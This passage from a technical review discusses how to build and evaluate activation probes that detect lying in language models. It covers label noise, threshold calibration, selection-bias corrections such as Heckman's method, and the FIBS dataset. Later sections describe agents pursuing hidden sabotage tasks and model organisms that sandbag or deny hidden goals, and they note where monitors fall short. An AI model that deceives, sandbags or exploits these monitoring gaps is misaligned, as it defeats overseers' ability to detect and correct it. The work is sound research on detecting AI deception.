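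A failure on held-out data does not identify its cause. On the deliberately wrong answers, the detectors scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. That test uses the Harm Pressure data, in which Cooney and colleagues' checker disputed the official answer for 34% of Llama's supposed lies and 13% of its supposedly honest replies. Suppose the checker was always right and every disputed label should be reversed. A perfect detector would then rank a "lie" above an "honest" reply with a probability of

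0.66 × 0.87 + ½ × (0.66 × 0.13 + 0.34 × 0.87) ≈ 0.77

where the second part counts ties as half. Bad labels could therefore explain a large part of the loss for Llama, but not all of it.

Good performance on held-out data can also be ambiguous, because that data may share an artefact with the training data. For Llama, the loss was smallest on the game, at 0.18 compared with 0.49 on the wrong answers, but the game's prompts can also instruct the model to lie.

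A builder who suspects that a detector relies on a particular cue can check with a confounder test set. A detector that relies on the cue will tend to score below 0.5, as most of the earlier probes did on von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test. Passing the test is evidence only about that cue, not about others the detector may rely on.

A builder who is comparing several prompts or versions of a model should score them all with one frozen probe. When Jayabahu compared pairs of prompts under which a model lied about equally often, the median difference in AUROC within a pair was 0.335 with refitted probes and 0.025 with a frozen one.

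### Harmless data for the threshold

The threshold needs a separate check on harmless examples that resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), for example, set the threshold of a text-similarity detector so that none of 192 harmless replies triggered an alarm. It then tested the detector on 192 new harmless replies from each of two models, using different request templates and source formats. The detector flagged 15 (7.8%) from one model and 69 (35.9%) from the other.

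Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since no alarms in 192 replies implies an alarm rate below about 1.6% on data of the same kind. Raising the threshold had also reduced the number of real cases caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the false alarms.

The second team in Taylor and colleagues' study made a similar mistake. It compared each model's probe scores with those on a small set of harmless conversations that the model had not written, which made one decoy look suspicious. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used the larger and more varied Alpaca data.

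Natarajan and colleagues subtract a probe's median score on Alpaca from all its other scores. This corrects for scores that are uniformly high, but it doesn't change how the probe ranks replies, and it doesn't correct for harmless scores being more spread out in real traffic than in Alpaca.

A detector's performance at its threshold can be worse than its AUROC suggests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to move a probe from one language model to another, and reports larger losses in recall than in AUROC. On one safety dataset, a probe caught 82% of positives at a 10% false-positive rate on the model it was trained on, and 55% after a simple transfer. Calibration on other models raised this to about 64%.

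The number of harmless examples also limits how precisely a test can measure the false-positive rate. If 10 out of 1,000 harmless conversations score above the threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. On 100,000 harmless conversations, that means anywhere from roughly 500 to 1,800 false alarms.

### A probe with 96% recall

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with the usual honest and dishonest instructions, then tested it on other kinds of deception, including role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging. They reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and recall of at least 96%, though Cooney and colleagues later corrected the recall to 73.2%. Because the test data came from different settings, the probe had already passed a harder test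 than a random split.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the higher figure only by setting the threshold as the released code did. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all harmless replies and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. Setting the threshold by reply gave the lower figure on the role-play data but did not change the AUROC.

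Very short replies could produce such an error. Suppose that 95 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.2 or less, and five more have one token each, scoring 0.9. Only 5 of the 9,505 tokens score above 0.2, far fewer than 1%, but a threshold of 0.2 flags 5% of the replies. It is unknown whether this happened in the released data.

Cooney and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on 31 models and tested it on prompted lies. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.84, with a range of 0.64 to 0.95. When they replaced the training data with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instruction pairs, the median fell only slightly, to 0.81, but accuracy on some models changed much more. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. Results for each model and dataset are therefore more useful than an average, especially if the operator plans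 to monitor only one model.

In 2026, a researcher posted a partial replication on an online forum. The researcher recalculated nine published AUROCs from the scores Apollo had released and got exactly the same values. The researcher also trained separate probes on the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data for each of five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and tested each probe on the other two datasets. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset but 0.468 across the 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, so they tended to rank the deceptive answers below the honest ones.

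In the sandbagging data, nearly all the deceptive answers were to questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones were to questions from a test of general knowledge. The source of the question alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained and tested on this dataset scored 0.99 to 1.00, even on the smallest model. They may have detected the subject of the question rather than deception, although nobody has shown this.

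In a follow-up, the researcher examined how much the reversal depended on which tokens the probe averaged. They replaced each sandbagging answer with a stock sentence that gave only the chosen option, then compared probes that averaged the whole reply with probes that averaged its last four tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B on 912 answers.

| Tokens averaged | Original answer | Stock sentence |
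|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The stock sentence raised one score by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. The 95% interval for the difference between these changes was 0.350 to 0.448, so sampling error in the test data can't explain the difference. A report that gave only the layer and the AUROC would omit a choice that determines whether the probe looks reversed or slightly better than chance. However, the stock sentence also removed the reasoning that justified the labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format.

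This replication is one person's work and does not show that the original probe fails. The researcher ran the small models on text written by the 70B model, and trained on the three deception datasets instead of the original instruction pairs. One control scored 0.9365, just below the minimum of 0.94 the researcher had set in advance. An early version of that control, with only about 17 honest dialogues in the test split, had scored from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. The replication is better evidence that a high score within one of these datasets does not imply success on another.

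Even if a detector kept its published recall in use, a much smaller share of its alarms would be real than on a balanced test set. The table shows this share at a 1% false-positive rate for a balanced test set and for 100,000 transcripts of which 100 are deceptive.

| Recall | Balanced test set | 100 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 99.0% | 8.8% |
| 73.2% | 98.7% | 6.8% |

In the larger set, the 99,900 honest transcripts produce 999 false alarms whichever recall figure is correct. The lower recall means 23 more missed lies, but it hardly changes the reviewers' workload. For half the alarms to be real at a recall of 73.2%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.07%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the operator would need around 4,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, but the role-play data contain only 84 honest dialogues.

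## Correcting for selection with a statistical model: reweighting and Heckman's method

A builder who finds that a detector has learned a selection artefact can collect better data or try to correct the existing data. Correction is simplest when the builder knows each example's chance of entering the dataset. In the earlier set of 1,000 transcripts, a filter kept 90% of those that were deceptive, wordy or both, and 5% of the rest. Before filtering, 10% of the wordy transcripts and 10% of the others were deceptive. Among the transcripts the filter kept, the share was still 10% for the wordy ones but 67% for the others.

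Inverse-probability weighting counts each of these transcripts as 1/p transcripts, where p was its chance of selection.

| | Kept | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy, deceptive | 18 | 1/0.9 | 20 |
| Wordy, honest | 162 | 1/0.9 | 180 |
| Not wordy, deceptive | 72 | 1/0.9 | 80 |
| Not wordy, honest | 36 | 1/0.05 | 720 |

The weighted counts equal the original ones, so the deceptive share is back to 10% in both groups. Logistic regression can use these weights directly, so an error on a transcript with a weight of 20 counts 20 times as much in training.

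Weighting makes the results less precise, because 36 transcripts now stand in for 720. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (252 × (1/0.9)² + 36 × 20²) ≈ 68

The 288 kept transcripts therefore carry about as much information as a random sample of 68. Labelling mistakes also matter more. If a deceptive transcript isn't wordy and the investigator labels it honest, it counts as 20 honest ones.

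### When the builder has to estimate the weights

These weights depend on the label, so the builder must know how the filter responds to deception as well as to wordiness. Usually a builder can only estimate how selection depends on the features, by comparing the dataset with the full, unlabelled traffic. Here the filter kept 180 of 200 wordy transcripts (90%) and 108 of the 800 others (13.5%). Weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.135 restore the right number of transcripts in each group, but 67% of those that are not wordy are still deceptive. The weights also move the overall deceptive share further from the true 10%, from 31% to 55%, because they give more influence to the group whose mix of labels the filter distorted.

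Weights based on features are right only if a lie and an honest reply with the same features have the same chance of selection. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) studies the effect of estimating the selection probabilities when this condition holds. The simplest estimate for a given kind of case is the number of such cases in the dataset divided by the number in the traffic. A small error matters most when the true probability is small. If the estimate is 0.04 instead of 0.05, the weight is 25 instead of 20. An error of the same size in a probability of 0.9 changes the weight by about 1%.

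For methods that penalise large weights in the model, Cortes and colleagues prove a limit on how much these errors can change the trained model's error rate. The limit grows with the square of the largest example weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases of the rarest kind. Halving the smallest selection probability doubles the largest example weight, which makes the limit four times as large. Bringing it back down takes 16 times as many of those cases. This is a worst case, so the actual effect may be much smaller.

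No two conversations have exactly the same activations, so a "kind of case" has to be a group of similar conversations. Cortes and colleagues formed such groups with a decision tree and tested the resulting weights on nine public datasets, where they made selection depend only on the features. They also tried kernel mean matching, which doesn't estimate selection probabilities but chooses weights that make the average features of the labelled cases match those of the unlabelled ones. Weights from the true selection probabilities and weights from the groups both reduced prediction error on all nine datasets, but kernel mean matching increased it on four. For Californian house prices, the normalised error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with the true probabilities, 0.375 with groups and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. The gains are probably larger than usual, because the researchers tried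 ten random selection rules for each dataset and reported the one under which correct weights helped most.

### Cases with no chance of selection

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every relevant kind of case has some chance of entering the dataset. If the filter had rejected every honest transcript that was not wordy, the builder would have none to multiply by 20, and all the remaining transcripts that were not wordy would be deceptive, whatever weights the builder chose. A very small chance of entering causes almost the same problem. If the filter kept each of those 720 honest transcripts with a probability of 0.1%, it would keep none of them nearly half the time.

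Aliased contrast pairs fail this condition by design. If the data contain no honest replies to an instruction to lie, reweighting can't show how a probe would treat such a reply. Examples written for the dataset have a related problem, since they were never in the traffic and so had no chance of being selected from it. The builder can instead weight each kind of case by its frequency in the traffic divided by its frequency in the dataset, but this can't help with conversations that the writer never thought of.

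Another option is to restrict the detector to cases that resemble its training data. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, point out that weights based on extreme probabilities can make training unstable. They train one network to recognise patients who resemble those in the study and another to make predictions for them. They report better results than existing corrections give on synthetic and partly synthetic data. A monitor could similarly send unfamiliar conversations to a person. However, Chauhan and colleagues consider studies that exclude only a small minority of patients. If a shop labels 2% of its conversations, most of its traffic may be unfamiliar.

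### Selection on something nobody recorded

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for cases where selection depends on something that also affects the outcome but is missing from the data. Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, illustrate this with college admissions. A researcher has test scores for every applicant but college results only for those who attended. If admissions officers also judged qualities that weren't recorded, the students they admitted may do better than rejected applicants with the same scores would have done.

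Heckman's original model predicts a number, so suppose the shop's investigator scores how misleading each reply is, instead of labelling it a lie or honest. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, set out the model as two equations. A reply enters the dataset when

zγ + u > 0

where z holds the recorded features that affect selection, γ holds their weights, and u is everything else that influenced the reviewer. The reply's score is

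xβ + ε

where x holds the features used for prediction, β holds their weights, and ε is whatever they leave unexplained. Both u and ε follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Their standard deviations are 1 and σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. If reviewers pick up on something that is missing from the features and really is a sign of a misleading reply, ρ is positive.

Across all replies, u averages zero. But a reply enters the dataset only if u is greater than −zγ, so among the selected replies u has a positive average,

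λ(zγ) = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. On average, ε rises by ρσ for each unit of u. The mean score among selected replies is therefore

xβ + ρσ λ(zγ)

and the second part is bias. The table shows its size when ρσ is 0.5.

| zγ | Chance of selection | λ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.76 |
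| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The bias is largest for replies that reviewers would normally skip, because a reviewer who picks one anyway must have had a strong unrecorded reason. Suppose an apology raises a reply's chance of selection from 16% to 84% but is unrelated to how misleading the reply is. Selected replies with an apology will still score 0.62 lower on average than those without one, because the bias is 0.14 rather than 0.76, and a model will learn that apologies are a sign of honesty.

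Weighting by the exact probabilities of 16% and 84% would change how much each group counts but not the average within each group, so it wouldn't remove this difference.

### The two-step estimator and its version for yes-or-no labels

Heckman's two-step estimator removes the bias by estimating λ for each reply:

1. Using all the replies, selected or not, fit a probit model of which ones reviewers selected. Probit is similar to logistic regression but uses the cumulative normal to turn the sum into a probability. This gives an estimate of γ, and from it a value of λ for each selected reply.
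2. Using only the selected replies, fit an ordinary linear regression of the score on the features, with λ as one extra feature. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β.

The shop scores a new conversation using xβ without the λ term, because that conversation has not gone through the reviewers' selection. The shop never needs labels for the rejected replies, but it does need their features for the first step.

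Most detectors predict a label, not a number, and adding λ to a logistic regression doesn't give the right correction. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, explain that the bias in a nonlinear model takes a different form. Chawla and Karakoulas (2005), in *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data*, use a bivariate probit model instead. It treats a reply as a lie when xβ + ε is above zero, with the standard deviation of ε set to 1, and fits both equations at once. Every reply falls into one of three groups with these probabilities:

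- selected and a lie: Φ₂(xβ, zγ, ρ)
- selected and honest: Φ₂(−xβ, zγ, −ρ)
- not selected: Φ(−zγ)

Φ₂ is the cumulative normal for two variables with the given correlation. Fitting the model means finding the β, γ and ρ that make the observed data most probable.

A reply for which xβ and zγ are both zero has an even chance of being a lie and an even chance of being selected. With ρ = 0.5, the probability that it is both selected and a lie is 1/3. Since half of such replies are selected, two-thirds of the selected ones are lies. Selection has doubled the odds of a lie, so the selection term for this kind of reply is log 2. When the selection probabilities are unknown, the model in effect estimates that term.

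### The exclusion restriction

The correction depends on distinguishing the effect of a feature from the effect of λ. In the apology example, the gap of 0.62 may exist because reviewers noticed something that nobody recorded, or because apologetic replies really are less misleading. Both explanations would produce the same selected scores and selection rates.

A variable that affects selection but not the outcome can settle this. The requirement for such a variable is called the exclusion restriction. Suppose the shop assigns replies to two reviewers at random. For a certain kind of reply, one reviewer selects 16%, with an average score of 3.76, and the other selects 84%, with an average score of 3.14. Both reviewers started with the same mix of replies, so the difference of 0.62 must come from selection. The two values of λ differ by 1.24, so ρσ is 0.62 / 1.24 = 0.5. Subtracting the bias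 of 0.76 from the first average and 0.14 from the second gives 3.00 for both, the true average for that kind of reply.

Without such a variable, λ depends on the same features as the prediction, and the regression can separate its effect from theirs only through λ's curvature. Mai and Wu note that λ is close to a straight line over a wide range. At −0.5, for instance, it is 1.14, and a straight line between its values at −1 and 0 would give 1.16. λ and the features are then nearly interchangeable in the regression, a problem called collinearity, and small chance variations in the data can shift a large effect from one to the other.

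Even with enough data to detect the curvature, the result assumes normally distributed errors. If the errors follow another distribution, the bias follows a different curve. If the true relation between a feature and the score is itself curved, the model may wrongly attribute that curve to selection. *Symmetric generalized Heckman models* (2022) replaces the normal distribution with a broader family that includes Student's t, which allows more extreme values, and lets the correlation vary between cases. The paper reports a better fit to data, but a better fit does not remove the need for a variable that affects only selection.

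Patrick Puhani reviewed simulation studies of Heckman's estimator in *The Heckman correction for sample selection and its critique* (2000) and recommended checking for collinearity before using it. Puhani found that when collinearity is high, ordinary regression on the selected cases is more robust, even though it ignores selection. Mai and Wu cite a more recent simulation in which uncorrected regression also did better than Heckman-type methods that had no valid exclusion restriction.

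Mai and Wu try to find the exclusion restriction automatically. Their method, Heckman-FA, starts with all the features that might affect selection and learns which of them to leave out of the prediction. Its squared error on new data was lower than that of uncorrected regression, by about 7% for crime rates in American communities and by 2.5% for risk scores of criminal defendants. The user must specify a plausible range for ρ in advance. The method also scores each choice partly by its fit to the selected cases, which can't establish that a feature has no effect on the outcome.

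A more modest approach is to try several values of ρσ and see how much the answer changes. If ρσ is 0, an apology does lower the score by 0.62. At 0.25 the real effect is half that, at 0.5 it is zero, and at 0.75 an apology makes a reply more misleading. A builder who can't rule out any of these values doesn't know whether the feature belongs in the detector.

### Results in machine learning

In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) tested the correction with neural networks on simulated data where the correlation ρ was 0.9. The networks had to give a range that would contain the outcome 90% of the time. The table covers the region where at most 30% of cases entered the training data. For the last two rows, Howe removed the variable that affected only selection.

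| Method | Outcomes within the range | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weights from the exact probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two steps | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two steps, no exclusion restriction | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, joint fit, no exclusion restriction | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Exact weights made the predictions worse, as feature-based weights did with the 1,000 transcripts. The exact weights gave the most influence to the cases that had been least likely to enter the data, and those cases had the most unusual errors. The last row shows the joint fit, which estimates both equations together, without the exclusion restriction. Its predictions were still badly biased, and it estimated ρ at 0.14. It seems to do well only because its ranges were so wide.

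The simulation favours Heckman's method because Howe generated the errors from the normal distribution that the method assumes. Howe also used real data on house prices and wine quality, but chose the selection rule and added an artificial variable to satisfy the exclusion restriction. In the regions that selection avoided, the two-step method's calibration error for house prices was 0.051, compared with 0.201 without correction and 0.235 with exact weights. The gap was smaller for wine, with errors of 0.138, 0.223 and 0.252 in the same order.

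Howe then applied the classic model to published AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report. Howe had no variable that affected whether a score was reported but not the score itself. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation was exactly 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine it.

There is less evidence for yes-or-no labels. Chawla and Karakoulas compared bivariate probit with several other methods on records from a charity's mailing campaign, which gave donation sizes only for people who responded. Bivariate probit ranked people best, while a method that extrapolated from the labelled cases failed. Most of the other methods were built on naive Bayes, so the difference may partly reflect the type of model. An ordinary probit model is a fairer comparison, and against it the correction also helped more on this dataset than on the other two with biased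 selection. But this was the only dataset in which selection depended on the label.

Mai and colleagues tested a related method by the economist William Greene, which combines a selection equation with logistic regression. They hid labels in three public datasets and measured accuracy on new cases.

| Training | Census | Credit risk | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 86.6% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
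| Selected labels, no correction | 62.4% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Greene's method | 62.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| BiasCorr, worst of four versions | 69.8% | 71.0% | 67.4% |
| BiasCorr, best of four versions | 85.8% | 71.6% | 69.2% |

Greene's method barely improved on no correction. Mai and colleagues propose BiasCorr, which trains a classifier on the labelled cases to predict the missing labels, then applies a modified version of Greene's method to the real and predicted labels together. On the census data, accuracy was about 70% when logistic regression predicted the missing labels and about 86% when a small neural network did.

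Guessing the missing labels would be risky for a detector with a selection artefact. Of the 1,000 transcripts, the filter rejected 692 that were not wordy, and 684 of those were honest. A classifier that had learned from the kept transcripts that such replies are usually deceptive would label all 692 as deceptive, and the next round of training would reinforce the mistake. The tests by Mai and colleagues don't cover this danger well, because they hid labels according to a recorded feature, such as having 12 or fewer years of education, and not according to anything like a reviewer's unrecorded hunch.

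Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models*, apply Heckman's idea to training data from several sources. They treat each source as a non-random sample of one population, with selection probabilities that depend on both the features and the outcome, and estimate a selection model for each. They prove that under certain conditions this gives a lower error across the population than ordinary training, and they report good results in simulations and on standard benchmarks. Their method handles yes-or-no labels, and the setting resembles a harm detector trained on many public datasets. But most of the datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain only one label, so a prompt with the other label had no chance of entering such a dataset. A selection equation with normal errors can't represent this, because it gives every case some chance of selection.

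### Requirements for a probe

No published work appears to apply Heckman's method to activation probes, so there are no results showing how well it would work on them. However, the method's requirements follow from its statistical model, and they are hard to meet.

The builder would first need a record of the rejected examples. The shop could store every transcript and run the rejected ones through the model to get their activations. A builder who filters synthetic messages could save the discarded ones. But nobody can record the messages that a writer never thought of, so the method could correct for the filtering but not for the writer's habits.

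Fitting the equations to activations would also be difficult. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear model can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even random ones. With 1,000 labelled replies and 4,000 dimensions, the prediction equation would fit every label perfectly, leaving no errors from which to estimate ρ. Unless the shop had many more rejected replies, the selection equation would have the same problem, and its estimated probabilities would all approach 0 or 1.

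Reducing the activations to a few dozen directions would avoid this. But if the builder drops a direction that influenced the reviewers, its effect becomes part of u. The model requires u to be unrelated to the remaining features, which may not hold because directions in a language model's activations are often correlated. A flexible classifier can also absorb the bias into its own predictions. In Howe's experiments, when a neural network was fitted jointly with the selection equation, the estimate of ρ could fall to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8, unless training began with ρ fixed at zero.

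Finally, the builder needs a variable that affects selection but not the label. Howe suggests looking at who annotated an example, which site or batch it came from, or any randomness in how the data were collected. The shop could tell reviewers to forward either the most suspicious 5% of their transcripts or the most suspicious 30%, choosing the instruction for each batch at random. The investigator who labels the transcripts should not know which instruction the reviewer had, since knowing could affect the label.

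Random assignment of reviewers would not be enough if they look for different things, because the model assumes that a stricter reviewer applies the same standard with a higher threshold. If one reviewer distrusts apologies and another distrusts short answers, a single number for strictness can't describe how their selections differ. Giving the same reviewer a different quota for each batch would come closer to what the model assumes.

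A team that can randomise quotas can also label a random sample of its transcripts. It would then know each transcript's probability of being selected and could use ordinary weights, without the normal errors that Heckman's method assumes. But if one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a random sample of 2,000 contains about two lies, far too few to train a probe. Heckman's method could use the hundreds of lies that reviewers had found, and the team could use the random sample as a rough check on the corrected model. If the model predicts two lies in the sample and the team finds 15, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

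## Redesigning the training data: variety, balance and targeted examples

Unlike reweighting and Heckman's method, which leave the examples as they are, redesigning the data changes the examples so that the features that usually accompany a lie no longer predict the label. If the shop's detector has learned that apologies go with honesty, the engineer can write lies that contain apologies and honest replies that don't, until lies make up half of the replies with an apology and half of those without. The engineer doesn't need to know how likely reviewers were to pick a given transcript.

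Balancing only works for features that someone has named. For the rest, builders rely on variety, hoping that each source of data has different quirks. The earlier calculation with Spanish and English passages shows when this should succeed. Let *a* be the shift in the average activation when a reply is a lie. Suppose the data come from k sources, and in each one lying also goes with a quirk that shifts the activation by a distance |b| in a direction of its own, unrelated to *a* and to the other quirks. A heavily penalised linear probe trained on equal amounts from each source points roughly along *a* plus the average of the quirks. For a lie in which one source's quirk runs the wrong way, its average score is proportional to

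|a|² − |b|² / k

If the quirk shifts the activation three times as far as lying does, using 28 sources instead of one raises the earlier score from −8 to 1 − 9/28, or about 0.7, and the probe classifies the lie correctly. But adding sources doesn't reduce the effect of a quirk they all share.

### How FIBS breaks the usual associations

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI made FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset they released in October 2026, both varied and balanced. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each built from a different source or by a different method. Exactly half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood.

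Nineteen families consist mainly of existing conversations with a follow-up question added. Suppose a chatbot has told a customer that a refund is on its way, and the customer asks whether that was true. "Yes" is a lie if there is no refund and honest if there is one. In 23 of the 28 families, all four combinations of an honest or deceptive context and an honest or deceptive final reply are equally common. In 39,250 transcripts, the final reply is stock text that appears under both labels, so a probe has to relate it to the earlier conversation to classify it.

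One family of examples pairs instructions to lie and instructions to tell the truth with both honest and dishonest answers. This separates lying from being told to lie, which occur together in the usual contrast pairs. Other families come from games in which some players have a secret role and must deceive the rest. They include true statements by the deceivers and lies by the innocent players. Innocent players seldom lie, so the researchers had a model replay their turns with an instruction to lie, then deleted the instruction from the transcript.

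To balance length, they sorted each family's final replies into ten groups from shortest to longest and removed examples of the more common label until the share of lies in each group was within six percentage points of the family's overall share. They did the same for the number of messages. If the overall share is half, a classifier that uses only the length group can reach an AUROC of at most about 0.56.

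They also found a selection effect in their own filtering. The judge models rejected many of the model-written lies but accepted all the stock ones, so stock text was becoming too common among the lies. The researchers capped it at 30% of the lies in the follow-up data.

A further filter kept a transcript only if four inexpensive judge models all agreed with its intended label. The researchers had generated 455,899 candidates. The judges evaluated more than 300,000 of them and 208,145 passed, so the filter removed at least three in ten of those evaluated.

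To estimate the remaining label noise, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, label a random sample from each family under the same written rules. Its labels differed from an estimated 0.74% of the existing ones (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%). This rate measures disagreement with one model rather than the true error rate. For 13 families, the researchers had also revised the rules beforehand, resolving some unclear points the way Fable already had.

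### Cues that remain in FIBS

The five families that contain on-policy replies also contain off-policy ones, to stop a probe from using on-policy text as a cue. Judging by the published counts, this probably worked better in some families than in others. In the family based on the game Among Us, lies make up 46% of the replies written without a deleted instruction and 55% of those written with one. In the family based on Werewolf, the figures are 33% and 100%.

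The follow-up families have a similar pattern. When both the context and the final reply are honest, a model wrote the reply without any extra instruction. For the other three combinations, the model usually followed an instruction that the researchers later deleted. Apart from stock text, replies written without such an instruction are therefore nearly always honest, while about two-thirds of those written with one are lies. A reply written under a deleted instruction may seem out of place in the remaining conversation, and von Klinski and colleagues' tests suggest that some probes respond to how expected a reply is. It is unknown whether the FIBS probes do so.

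Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma 3 27B and a version of it modified not to refuse requests wrote 47% of the final replies and most of the lies written under instructions that were later deleted. They balanced length and message count, but not which model wrote each reply. They also warn that only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning, that nearly all the text is off-policy for the models they monitor, and that most of the situations are artificial.

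The positive examples also leave out statements that are true but misleading. Berger (2026) shows in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably deceive with such statements. Balancing the examples of falsehood doesn't help with this kind of deception, because it involves no false statements.

### From follow-up questions to agents

To monitor an agent, the researchers add a question after each of its steps, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They supply the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn and subtract one probe score from the other. The subtraction cancels out anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally.

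Apollo Research had earlier found a related benefit from adding a question about deception after the response. A probe trained on role-play separated honest replies from deceptive ones, but did not separate deceptive replies from ordinary, unrelated ones. Another probe, trained on activations after a question about whether the last response was deceptive, with the answer "No", separated deceptive replies from unrelated ones nearly perfectly.

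On the agent benchmark SHADE-Arena, the best FIBS probe narrowly outperformed text monitors, with an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.977. On BashArena, another agent benchmark, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, one of the three largest models tested, a FIBS probe's detection rate for steps taken after the agent began its hidden task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

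As in Goyal and colleagues' study, the activations could reflect a system prompt that the text detectors did not see. Here, that prompt assigned the hidden task. An agent that developed a harmful aim by itself would have no such prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the harmless steps of the test itself, but an operator would have to set it in advance.

### Quantity, variety and probe size

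Performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising as Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from about 3,000 transcripts to 152,980, but the later gains were mostly small. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC by 0.003 to 0.010 on Qwen3.5-397B, depending on the probe. The largest gain was 0.175, for one type of probe on Kimi K3.

To isolate the effect of variety, they kept the number of transcripts fixed and changed the number of families, training 640 probes in all. Using more families clearly helped in only 16 of 108 comparisons and slightly hurt in one. Nearly all the gains came with 6,000 transcripts. At that size, the clear gains from using more than one family ranged from 0.016 to 0.049 AUROC. With 39,000 transcripts, 28 families did about as well as 14.

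Variety could still help despite this result. No single family has more than about 7,500 training examples, so the researchers could not test 39,000 transcripts from one source. A single family can also include many kinds of follow-up question, and the 19 follow-up families are built in much the same way. In the earlier formula, adding such families may increase k without removing the quirks they share. The experiment also measured only agent monitoring, and variety might matter more for other lies.

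The researchers tested four types of probe. The linear probe and the small neural network read only the last token, while the covariance probe and the axial probe read every token in the final question and answer. The covariance probe summarises how activations vary together across those tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer. The table gives AUROCs on Kimi K3, except in the last column, which gives the median for eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal.

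| Probe | Parameters | New FIBS transcripts | SHADE-Arena | Hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 43,000 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Small network | 11.0 million | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Axial | 8.1 million | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The covariance probe had half as many parameters as the small network but did better, so reading more tokens probably mattered more than size. On most of the other larger models, the four probes scored within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. They were also nearly equal on hidden goals, even though two of them had been far better on new FIBS transcripts. Part of that advantage may therefore come from patterns specific to FIBS.

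Every probe also did far worse on the smallest monitored model in each family, but the experiments don't show whether small models represent falsehoods less clearly or are simply worse at the tasks.

### Denials of hidden goals

The agents' lies contradicted things they had read or done. When a model trained to have a hidden goal lies about that goal, it may contradict only what it learned in training, and FIBS contains few such cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on eight model organisms, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. The test compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have.

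The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that conceal what they assume about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately fails maths questions. At a 2% false-positive rate, its median recall was 40%. A simpler method had the same median AUROC as the probe, 0.91. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers.

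The researchers suspect that the maths model didn't really believe it had the goal when they questioned it. When they showed it one of its own wrong answers to a maths question before questioning it, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the wrong answer also put evidence of the lie into the conversation, which made the case more like those in FIBS.

The eighth model recommends a fictional computing company, but only when the system prompt marks the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers and only 2% of its denials to users on the free plan, where it has no such goal. This is a demanding test because the prompts differ in a single line. An auditor who talks to the model only as a free user would find nothing, and the researchers list this dependence on context as a limitation.

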